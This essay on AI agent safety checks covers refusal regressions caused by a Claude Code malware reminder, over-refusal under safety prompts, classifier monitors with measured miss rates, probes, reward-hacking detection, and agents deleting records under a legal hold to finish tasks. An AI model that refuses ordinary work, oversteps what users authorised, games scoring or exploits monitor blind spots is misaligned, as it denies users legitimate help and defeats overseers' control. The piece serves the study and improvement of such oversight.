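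Anthropic had apparently fixed the problem once before. The user on Hacker News believed an earlier discussion there was the only reason for that fix, and the thread's title describes the new refusals as a regression, a fault that returns after a fix. Anthropic removed the reminder from Claude Code's file-reading tool in version 2.1.126, on 1 May 2026. In its changelog, Anthropic (2026) says the reminder could cause "spurious refusals" and needless remarks that a file was not malware, and attributes this to "legacy models". rentierdigital instead blames Claude Opus 4.7, which was two weeks old at the time and follows instructions more literally than its predecessors. Both explanations could be partly right, since a reminder written for one model can work badly with several others.

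Three refusals out of five is very weak evidence. Even if the five subagents were independent, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People also report failures far more often than uneventful runs. Most importantly, the report has no comparison group without the reminder. All five subagents used the same model, harness and instructions, and differed only in which files they read first.

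Even so, the reminder very likely caused the refusals. A subagent cited it, and although a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, Anthropic, which wrote the reminder, reached the same conclusion and removed it for that reason.

The refusals count as contamination, because Anthropic didn't intend to stop agents from editing ordinary code. But they don't much resemble the survey effects. Nobody had told the Americans who rated Al Gore after Bill Clinton to treat the two men alike, whereas the subagents had an instruction that they could reasonably read as a ban on editing. Anthropic could probably have fixed that instruction by rewriting a sentence. If safety text also primes agents, making some ideas more prominent whatever it instructs, then even a perfectly worded check could change later behaviour. The malware case shows that a badly scoped instruction can stop an agent from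 working, but it provides almost no evidence about priming.

### Reminders in long conversations

Anthropic also adds reminders to conversations in its chat products. The published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, in *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), describes one of them, the long-conversation reminder, in the most detail. Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions as a conversation grows. Under the prompt, Claude should follow the reminder where it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. A similar exception might have prevented some problems for Claude Code's users.

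The prompt also states that Anthropic's reminders will never loosen Claude's restrictions. This is a sensible protection because a user can type text that looks like a message from Anthropic, and Claude can distrust any such text that encourages bad behaviour. It also means a reminder that misfires is more likely to make Claude too cautious than not cautious enough.

A model may also treat genuine messages from its own harness as suspicious. In version 2.1.207 of Claude Code, Anthropic fixed a fault in which harmless system-generated updates triggered false warnings of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads.

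Users have complained about the long-conversation reminder since at least September 2025. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem* objects that the reminder tells Claude to stop calling the user's ideas valuable, look for flaws in their thinking and watch them for symptoms of mental illness. Users could see this in Claude's displayed reasoning. The article calls it "dehumanizing surveillance".

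In *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post co-written with an AI model, Mary recommends that users answer the reminder's questions in advance, for example by stating that they are not in crisis. If this works, the conversation then contains conflicting instructions from the company and the user.

Some of what these users dislike is probably the intended effect. Under the Opus 4.5 prompt, Claude should stay alert to mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, and a user who is losing touch with reality may need a less enthusiastic partner. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes similar guidance for people who mention suicide or self-harm. Claude should treat them with compassion and direct them towards human help. But making Claude cold towards a healthy person editing a novel would be contamination.

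Neither complaint establishes how often that happens. The people who complained didn't compare long conversations with and without the reminder, and a model's tone can drift over a long conversation anyway. Outsiders would also struggle to make the comparison, because they can't see everything that Anthropic adds. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these prompts, notes that Anthropic hasn't published crucial parts of Claude's system prompt.

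### A line about word counts

Anthropic has better evidence about an instruction unrelated to safety. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. One was a line in the system prompt meant to make Claude less wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task required more detail.

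Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no loss of quality, and released it on 16 April with Opus 4.7. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

This is much stronger evidence than the malware reports because Anthropic compared the same models with and without the text. A company can easily miss such an effect. The first tests did not detect it, and an operator who checks only whether a safety reminder prevents unsafe actions could also miss a drop in the quality of ordinary work.

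The size of the effect is uncertain. If a company runs enough evaluations, one will probably show a small drop by chance, although seeing it in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic also found that the line caused the drop in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the same line might have been harmless elsewhere. The cause may simply be that a model has less room to plan when it has to keep its text between tool calls short.

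Another of the three changes, introduced on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from any Claude Code session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools, because it could no longer see why it had made its earlier decisions. An operator deleting an old safety check from an agent's context should therefore be careful about deleting the agent's reasoning with it.

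### Removing most of the prompt

By July 2026, Anthropic had concluded that it was giving its newest models too many instructions. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Anthropic had written strong rules for earlier models to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, knowing the rules would sometimes be wrong. One rule was to write no comments in code by default. This prevented many incorrect comments, but it was bad advice for complicated code that needed explaining. The replacement rule is to match the style of the surrounding code.

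Anthropic also found contradictory instructions in records of its own staff's sessions. Single requests included instructions both to leave suitable documentation and not to add comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do it. A safety check could require similar extra thinking even when it doesn't change the agent's final choice. If the file-clearing agent has been instructed to finish without interrupting the user, a question about permission gives it another conflict to resolve.

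Taken together, the lines behind the 80% figure may have made little difference to coding by Anthropic's newest models when they were removed. But a coding evaluation may not detect whether an agent has become slightly more likely to delete something it shouldn't, and the company reports no measure of that.

Anthropic adds that its earlier models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context window than at the start. A reminder attached to the latest file read would have come after the user's original request, which might help explain why the malware reminder was so hard to ignore.

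### Warnings and false memories in a simulated laboratory

Controlled experiments show the benefits and drawbacks of safety text more clearly. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, each with its own job. The agents messaged one another and could run code that controlled a laboratory robot. Shortly after the agents started a legitimate project, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction to mix chemicals that would explode. The researchers wanted to see whether the agents would pass the instruction on and eventually carry it out.

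The researchers tried two kinds of safety text. One was a general safety instruction in each agent's system prompt. In the passive version, the agent was told to beware of suspicious messages, and in the active version it was also told to stop them from spreading. The other, which the researchers called a vaccine, was a false memory of a malicious request, placed at the start of the agent's history. In the passive version the agent had only refused the request, and in the active version it had also warned the other agents. The remembered requests had nothing to do with explosions. In one, someone asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address.

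For each defence, the researchers ran 36 simulations with each of five OpenAI models and counted how many ended without an explosion. In a separate experiment, they tested whether the defences made agents less likely to comply with harmless requests. They took 30 agents, each with a history of seven messages, from simulations that had contained no safety text, and added one of the defences. They then gave each agent a harmless but unusual request, and another model judged whether it had complied.

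| Safety text | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions reduced explosions but made the agents refuse far more harmless requests. The worst case was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which accepted 91.7% of harmless requests without safety text and 16.7% with the active instruction. The active memory prevented explosions about as well as either instruction, without a detectable increase in refusals of harmless requests. The passive memory's smaller reduction in explosions could be due to chance.

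The averages combine models with very different results. With two of the five models, each instruction prevented every explosion. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, the share of runs without an explosion *fell* from 86.1% to 66.7% under the active instruction. That drop is based on 36 runs per condition and could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test safety text on every model it will be used with.

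It isn't obvious why the memories had such small side effects. One possibility is that a warning about suspicious messages leaves the agent to decide what counts as suspicious, and it may include requests that are merely unusual. A remembered example of a clearly malicious request may give the agent a better idea of what counts. If so, the malware reminder and the laboratory instructions failed in a similar way, because both left the agent to guess how widely to apply them. Peigné and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also didn't test filler text of the same length, so some of the change could have come from adding any text at all.

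The requests were deliberately odd, so an operator would see a smaller fall in acceptance in ordinary work. The models are also old; the newest is from August 2024. I expect current models to be better at telling odd requests from dangerous ones, but that also needs testing.

### Telling agents to quit when unsure

A safety instruction can have smaller drawbacks. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents explicit permission to abandon a task. They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The user's requests are innocent but leave out something important. In the paper's opening example, a user asks the agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith. An agent that is free to quit can stop and ask rather than risk letting in the wrong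 person.

Twelve models attempted 144 such tasks under three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Someone who knew nothing about ToolEmu or the experiment wrote the third prompt, so that it wouldn't be tailored to the test. Another language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

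The third prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Simply giving agents permission to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" and need a firm instruction to overcome it.

| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, told to quit | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, told to quit | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
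| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The average drop in helpfulness is a little misleading because it includes models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored the instruction. Among the six proprietary models, which mostly quit more often, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average and safety rose by 0.64. The safety gain still seems worth the lost helpfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three quarters of its tasks but lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues think that agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway, which fits the low helpfulness scores at baseline.

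However, every task in ToolEmu was designed to lead the agent into a harmful action. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a routine job, where quitting is usually a mistake. An agent that clears old files can almost never rule out negative consequences completely, so if it follows the third prompt literally, it might clear very few files. Bonagiri and colleagues found that the text made agents only slightly less useful, partly because they didn't test harmless requests like the ones that led Peigné and colleagues to find a large loss. An operator needs to test such text on both risky and harmless tasks before deploying it.

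### When the context gets longer

Every check also lengthens the context, and length alone may change how often an agent refuses. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Refusals Fail* using AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks and harmless counterparts. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task and measured how often four models refused.

With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the size of the drop is unclear because the paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

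These changes may have little to do with the models' tendency to avoid harm. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that can no longer follow its task may produce something that looks like a refusal, or may fail to detect a harmful request. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and question whether the refusal rate is a good measure of safety.

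GPT-4.1-nano completed more harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or encyclopedia articles than when it was random tokens, and it completed the fewest when the padding was descriptions of other tasks. Padding reduced performance less when it came before the task than when it came after, possibly because the instructions were then closer to the point where the model had to act. These results measure how well the agent performed, so they don't show that one kind of text made it more cautious than another.

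A single safety question adds perhaps 20 tokens, a ten-thousandth of the longest padding, so its length is unlikely to matter. Reminders on every file read add far more. If each reminder and the agent's response to it take 200 tokens, an agent that reads 300 files accumulates 60,000 tokens of safety text. Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding. Real safety text is coherent and arrives gradually, so it may do less damage than a block of random tokens. Still, if an agent behaves differently after many checks, the cause may be the added length rather than the content of the checks.

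### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies inserts a safety question partway through an agent's run and measures the agent's later, unrelated actions. Neither do the experiments by Armstrong, by Martorell and Bianchi, or by Hsu and Arnesen. Someone may have run such an experiment, but these studies can't substitute for it.

Peigné and colleagues come closest to testing mid-run checks. They added safety text to agents that already had a history, then made a request unrelated to the danger the text described. But they put the text at the start of the agent's context, as if it had always been there, and judged only how the agent dealt with the one request that followed. For simplicity, they assumed that an agent would behave the same whether it had the safety text from the start or received it later. A test of mid-run checks would need to examine that assumption. Their instructions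 also told the agents how to treat incoming messages, whereas an agent asked about permission only has to answer.

There is good evidence that safety *instructions* can change how agents treat harmless requests, but we don't yet know whether a safety question at step 12 changes what an agent does with an unrelated folder at step 35.

### Why keep checks in the context

Keeping all safety text away from agents because of the malware reminder would probably be a mistake. In the laboratory simulation, the active memory reduced explosions from about 23% of runs to 10%. Dai and Wang's rules cut abnormal runs by coding agents by more than half, and an explicit rule about internet use almost eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets. These are large benefits from a few lines of text, which operators can add without retraining the model or having access to its internal activity.

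Text in the context can also give the agent information it lacks. If a monitor only blocks the deletion of the backups, an agent that doesn't know why may try another way to get the same result. A sentence explaining which folders the user meant can change the whole plan. Anthropic made a change of this sort in November 2026. When safeguards stop a subagent, Claude Code now tells the main agent to retry with a narrower request or inform the user, rather than do the blocked work itself.

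Some contamination can be worth accepting. In the earlier made-up example, the question at step 12 prevented 10 forbidden deletions in every 100 runs and left 12 more jobs unfinished. The question is clearly worthwhile if the files are irreplaceable backups and the user only has to repeat the request when a job is unfinished, but it may not be if the files are easy to restore and a person has to deal with every unfinished job. An operator can judge this only after measuring both effects, and Anthropic hasn't published figures for how much malware its reminder prevented.

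The case for keeping safety text in the context is strongest when the text is meant to influence the agent, and much weaker when a check only needs to produce a verdict. In the Hacker News thread about the malware reminder, one commenter pointed out that the harness could have run the same analysis and, if the file was harmless, rewound the conversation to the point before it asked.

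## What do out-of-band monitors solve, and what still gets back in?

A harness can check an agent without leaving a question in its context by getting a verdict and then rewinding the conversation, as the Hacker News commenter suggested. A separate model can also review the agent's actions, software can read the model's internal activity, or the harness can wait until the work is finished and then ask for a report. Each of these keeps the question away from the agent while it works. But somebody has to act on the verdict, usually by sending the agent a message.

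### A separate classifier

Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic suspected that many users had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described the system). Without the classifier's review, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can undo changes. The classifier reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes elsewhere on the computer, so it would review the file-clearing agent's deletions.

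The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier is told to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token that either allows or blocks the action. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the classifier gets the same prompt with a different last instruction, to reason carefully before deciding, and this second decision is final. The provider can reuse most of the computation from the first stage because only the last instruction has changed.

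Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher, because the set includes only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged later, and so leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

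In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, an instruction to "clear old files" may or may not cover the backups folder.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else, including the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent can write a persuasive but wrong justification, such as claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes tool output because hidden malicious instructions usually arrive there. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic tried including both. When shown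 only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The agent's earlier answers can't affect the classifier's verdict. If the agent wrote at step 12 that deleting the backups was within bounds, the classifier never receives that statement. But the classifier lacks some useful facts. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. It will also miss an agent whose reasoning reveals a bad plan while its actions still look harmless.

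### The August 2026 update

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

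The gap is so large that auto mode is very probably better than a person clicking through requests. But the testers had none of their own files at stake, so a developer protecting real work might do better than 13.6%. Auto mode's miss rate of 11% is lower than the earlier 17%, most likely because these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas judging the overeager actions depended on what a user had meant.

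Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Repeated checks also made the human testers worse at refusing dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

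### What returns to the agent

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial, the classifier's reason, and a reminder to look for a safer path. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

Auto mode adds warnings in two other cases. A probe scans tool output before the agent reads it. If a web page or file seems to contain a prompt injection, the harness adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and keep to what the user asked. When a subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews the subagent's whole record, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness puts a security warning before the subagent's results and passes both to the main agent.

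These messages are meant to change what the agent does, and they often should. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto, whose agent had drifted from the original request, says the denial "made sense and explained why". But a false denial presents an acceptable action as dangerous, and the agent keeps reading it for the rest of the run.

False denials are rare per action but not per long run. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a false block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false denial in n reviewed actions is

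1 − 0.996ⁿ

For 200 reviewed actions, this is about 55%. The first stage alone would produce an average of 17 false denials over those actions, instead of 0.8.

Gusto's own figures look much lower. Its team found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026, including correct denials. The simplest explanation is that most sessions contain far fewer than 200 reviewed actions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. The errors are also probably not independent. An agent whose upload has been wrongly blocked may try a similar upload next, so false denials would concentrate in fewer sessions. Gusto's work may also differ from that of Anthropic's employees, and neither company reports what share of its denials were wrong.

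A false denial is therefore unlikely in a twenty-minute job, but an operator should probably expect one in a run like one Vorwerck describes at the self-driving company Nuro, where an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

Anthropic argues that a false denial sets the agent back by only a single retry, because the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. That may be true of the blocked action, but the argument doesn't account for the agent's later actions. If the classifier wrongly blocks the deletion of one folder of old logs, the agent might skip other folders that the user wanted cleared. The published error rates don't measure this, because they cover only the classifier's verdicts, not what the agent does afterwards.

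A harness could avoid the problem by discarding the blocked step and having the model generate a new one, so the agent never sees the denial. But the model would often propose the same deletion again, since its context would be unchanged. The reason for a denial is useful because it enters the context and influences what the agent does next, which is also why it can contaminate later steps.

### The monitor has a context too

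A classifier is a language model, so its verdict on an action can also depend on the rest of its input. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested this by varying how many of an agent's actions a monitor reviews at once.

They started with correct plans for a customer-service agent in an online shop and made faulty copies of each plan by changing one action. For example, the agent might exchange an item for a version the customer hadn't requested. The shop's software would have accepted every faulty action, so the monitor couldn't rely on an error message. The monitor reviewed the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of a plan, always ending with the action that differed. It could read the results of all earlier actions, but the actions under review hadn't run yet.

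The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, the main monitor in the study, rejected each kind of plan.

| Actions reviewed at once | Faulty plans rejected | Correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% |

With eight actions, the monitor rejected nearly everything, so its high rejection rate for faulty plans doesn't show that longer reviews are safer. The gap between the two columns, which measures how well the monitor told faulty plans from correct ones, fell from 60 points with two actions to under 4 with eight.

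All six monitors that Han and colleagues tested did best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time, both in the shop and in a second setting where agents used several apps. Reviewing one shop action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Llama, rejecting 98.5% of faulty plans and 3.2% of correct ones. When it reviewed eight at a time, it rejected every plan, faulty or correct.

Missing information was the main cause, at least in the shop. When the researchers supplied the results of the earlier actions in the group, Llama's rejection of correct eight-action plans fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. Adding meaningless padding did not produce a similar drop. In the second setting, supplying the available results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, so something else also contributed. The instructions told the monitors never to treat a missing result as evidence of an error,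 but the monitors did so more often as the groups got longer.

The exact rates call for some caution because the shop had only 31 correct plans, and because the monitors rejected correct steps less often when a model had drafted them than when they came from the reference plans. But false rejections rose with length in the model's drafts too.

Auto mode's classifier reads no tool output and still blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, which seems to conflict with these results, but the tasks differ. Auto mode reviews one action at a time and mainly checks whether the user authorised it, which is often clear from the user's own messages. Han's monitors needed tool output because they had to check details such as whether an order number matched an earlier lookup. Anthropic has since given its classifier some selected facts, which supply missing information without exposing the classifier to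 arbitrary web page content. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now gets the project's current status, and before the agent uploads code, it gets information on whether the destination is public.

Reviewing actions in groups uses fewer tokens per action. In Han's study, each review used about 655 tokens plus 135 for each action, or 463 tokens per action in groups of two and 217 in groups of eight. In the shop, saving those tokens would have removed almost all of Llama's ability to tell good plans from bad. If the harness then returned each rejection to the agent with a reason, the effect of the monitor's context on its judgments would enter the agent's context.

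### Asking in a side branch

In a side branch, the harness copies the agent's context, asks a question in the copy, and then discards the copy. Claude Code lets users do this by hand with the /btw command. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the model answers from the conversation so far, without tools, and neither the question nor the answer enters the conversation history. The agent can keep working in the meantime.

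A side branch costs little because it begins with exactly the same text as the main run. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the provider charges a lower rate for rereading text it has already processed. So even late in a long run, most of the extra cost of a safety question comes from the question and its answer. If the stored computation has expired, the provider has to process the whole conversation again.

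A harness could ask the step-12 question out of band, log the answer and continue the main run with its context unchanged. The question then can't affect step 35, because the main run never contains it. If the operator only wants a record of the agent's view, this removes the contamination completely.

Asking in a separate branch works only if the branch can't change anything else the agent will read. *BTW side questions* describes a similar command in OpenClaw, an agent people can use through chat apps. In some sessions that run on Codex, a side question can use the same shell tools as the main conversation. If the model creates or deletes a file while answering, the main agent may come across the change later. Similar commands also differ in what they return. In Claude Code, /fork runs a copy of the conversation as a separate session, but /subtask gives work to a subagent, which Anthropic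 says reports back into the main conversation.

Asking a question in a side branch keeps it out of the agent's later work, but the question can still affect the answer. Martorell and Bianchi discarded every question they asked, as a side branch does, and the models' internal activity still shifted sharply when they answered. A copy of the file-clearing agent that has just read a question about permission may notice that the user never mentioned backups. The main agent, which never reads the question, may delete them anyway. The copy's "No" would be a useful warning about the action, but a poor record of what the main agent had considered. An operator who compared that answer with the deletion might suspect the main agent of knowingly breaking a rule it had not thought about.

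The wording of the question can add to this. OpenClaw tells the model to answer only the side question and not to resume the main task. In sessions that run on Codex, it also tells the model to treat everything before the question as reference material, not as active instructions. This is a sensible way to stop the copy from continuing the deletions, but it also makes the model answer as a commentator on the task, and it may answer differently as the agent about to act.

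Order effects can also return inside the branch. Claude Code includes up to 20 earlier side questions and answers with each new one, until the user clears them, so that a person can ask follow-ups. But if a harness used the same design for a permission question before every deletion, the tenth answer would be generated with the previous nine in context. An operator who wants independent answers should start each branch from the main run alone.

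Anthropic also offers an automatic version called "You should know", which is off by default. During longer tasks, a side agent without tools occasionally rereads the conversation, looks for something the user may have missed, such as a result that may be wrong, and shows the user a short note. The note enters the main agent's context only if the user sends it. This works well when somebody is there to read the notes, but it doesn't help when an agent runs unattended overnight.

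### Reading internal activity

A probe reads numbers that the model has already computed while doing its work. It doesn't ask the model anything, so it adds nothing to the context and avoids the distortion that a question can cause. However, the operator needs access to the model's internal activity, which API customers usually don't have.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the best public account of probes in a real product. Google uses such probes to detect users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The probes read users' prompts, not an agent's actions, but the researchers found that a probe trained on short texts can fail on long ones, which matters for agents too.

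The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up a tenth of that average in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about one nine-thousandth in a 900,000-token prompt. This probe missed 99.1% of harmful requests in long prompts. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token still missed 87.9%. The researchers then averaged the scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average, so that harmless text elsewhere couldn't dilute the signal. The new probe missed 3.0% and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

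It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. An agent's mistake can develop the same way. Listing folders, choosing the largest and deleting it might each look normal, and the problem might be clear only from the whole sequence.

Probes take so little compute that Google can run them on everything and save language models for the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

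*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to behavior closer to what an agent does. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, found a clear internal signal when models exploit a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, and built probes to detect it. But a probe detects only what its builders trained it to detect, so one built for this kind of cheating may not react to an agent that misunderstands which files it is allowed to delete.

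Newer tools turn internal activity into ordinary text, so researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, one to describe a piece of internal activity (a list of numbers) in words and the other to rebuild the numbers from that description. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have carried. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

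The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding. It doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so a fluent description of a model's internal processing could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that can help within about 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Having less written reasoning doesn't weaken auto mode's classifier, which never read it, but monitors that do read it will miss more.

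Lindsey concludes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Even with a perfect probe, the operator would still have to decide what to do when it fires. In auto mode, when the probe that looks for prompt injections fires, the system adds a warning to the agent's context.

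### Asking after the work is finished

The harness can also prompt the agent, once it has finished, to report whether it followed its instructions. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method like this, called "confessions", in which it trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate report on how well it had complied with its instructions. During training, the reward for the report depended only on the report's honesty, and admitting a fault didn't lower the reward for the answer. Training therefore gave the model little incentive to hide faults in the report, and it often admitted faults that its answer had concealed.

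The request for a report comes after the answer, so it can't affect that answer unless someone tells the agent in advance to expect it. An announcement at the start of the run would be a reminder like any other and would stay in the context throughout.

The report comes too late to save the backups, though it may help somebody restore them quickly. An honest report can also be inaccurate. An agent that never realised the backups were off limits can sincerely report that it followed every instruction. After compaction, the details of a deletion at step 12 may no longer be in the context when the agent writes its report at step 300.

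An earlier in-context check could also influence the report. If the harness asked about permission at step 12 and the agent answered "Yes", that answer is still in its context when it describes what it did. The agent might repeat it instead of looking at the deletion again. Armstrong's experiments with one-word answers make this plausible, though they don't show how strong the effect would be in a long report.

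Many sessions also continue after the first task. If the user then says "now clear the downloads folder", the agent starts that job with its report on the first task still in its context. The agent could become reluctant to delete anything if it had reported deleting too much, or bolder if it had reported no problems. Taking the report in a side branch would prevent both effects.

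## How could contamination be measured in an agent?

Researchers can measure contamination by saving an agent's run just before a check, continuing it many times with different text inserted, and comparing what the agent does next. The closest published experiment, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), couldn't separate the effect of a question's content from the effect of the interruption. The researchers gave agents tasks that they could finish only by breaking a documented rule. One task was to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which was impossible without deleting records under a legal hold. Extra prompts urged the agent to finish. In some conditions, a scripted user also sent a message whenever the agent completed a step of its plan.

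Across three open-weight models, agents broke the rule in 68.8% of runs without user messages, and in 41.7% of runs where the user kept asking whether they were confident in what they had just done, and why. The rate also fell to 47.2% when the message was only "(No user response.)". Every run with messages had an approval step that delayed the agent's first change to a file or database, so the pause or the extra turn, rather than the questions, could explain most of the drop. Lee and colleagues counted only violations of the rule at stake, so their results don't show whether the questions affected unrelated work.

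### Five ways to continue from step 12

A researcher could run a cleaner test on the file-clearing agent by saving its context and a copy of the server's files just before it chooses its action at step 12, so that every continuation starts from the same state. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this method to search agents, replaying a run from its log with one document missing from the search results.

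One pair of runs isn't enough to measure contamination, because an agent's results vary even when nothing is changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero didn't remove the variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study.

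The researcher would continue the run many times under each of five conditions:

| Condition | What enters the agent's context at step 12 |
|---|---|
| Untouched | Nothing |
| Neutral question | An unrelated question of equal length, and the agent's answer |
| Side branch | Nothing, because a discarded copy answers the safety question |
| Kept answer | The safety question and the agent's own answer |
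| Fixed answer | The safety question and a Yes or No written by the researcher |

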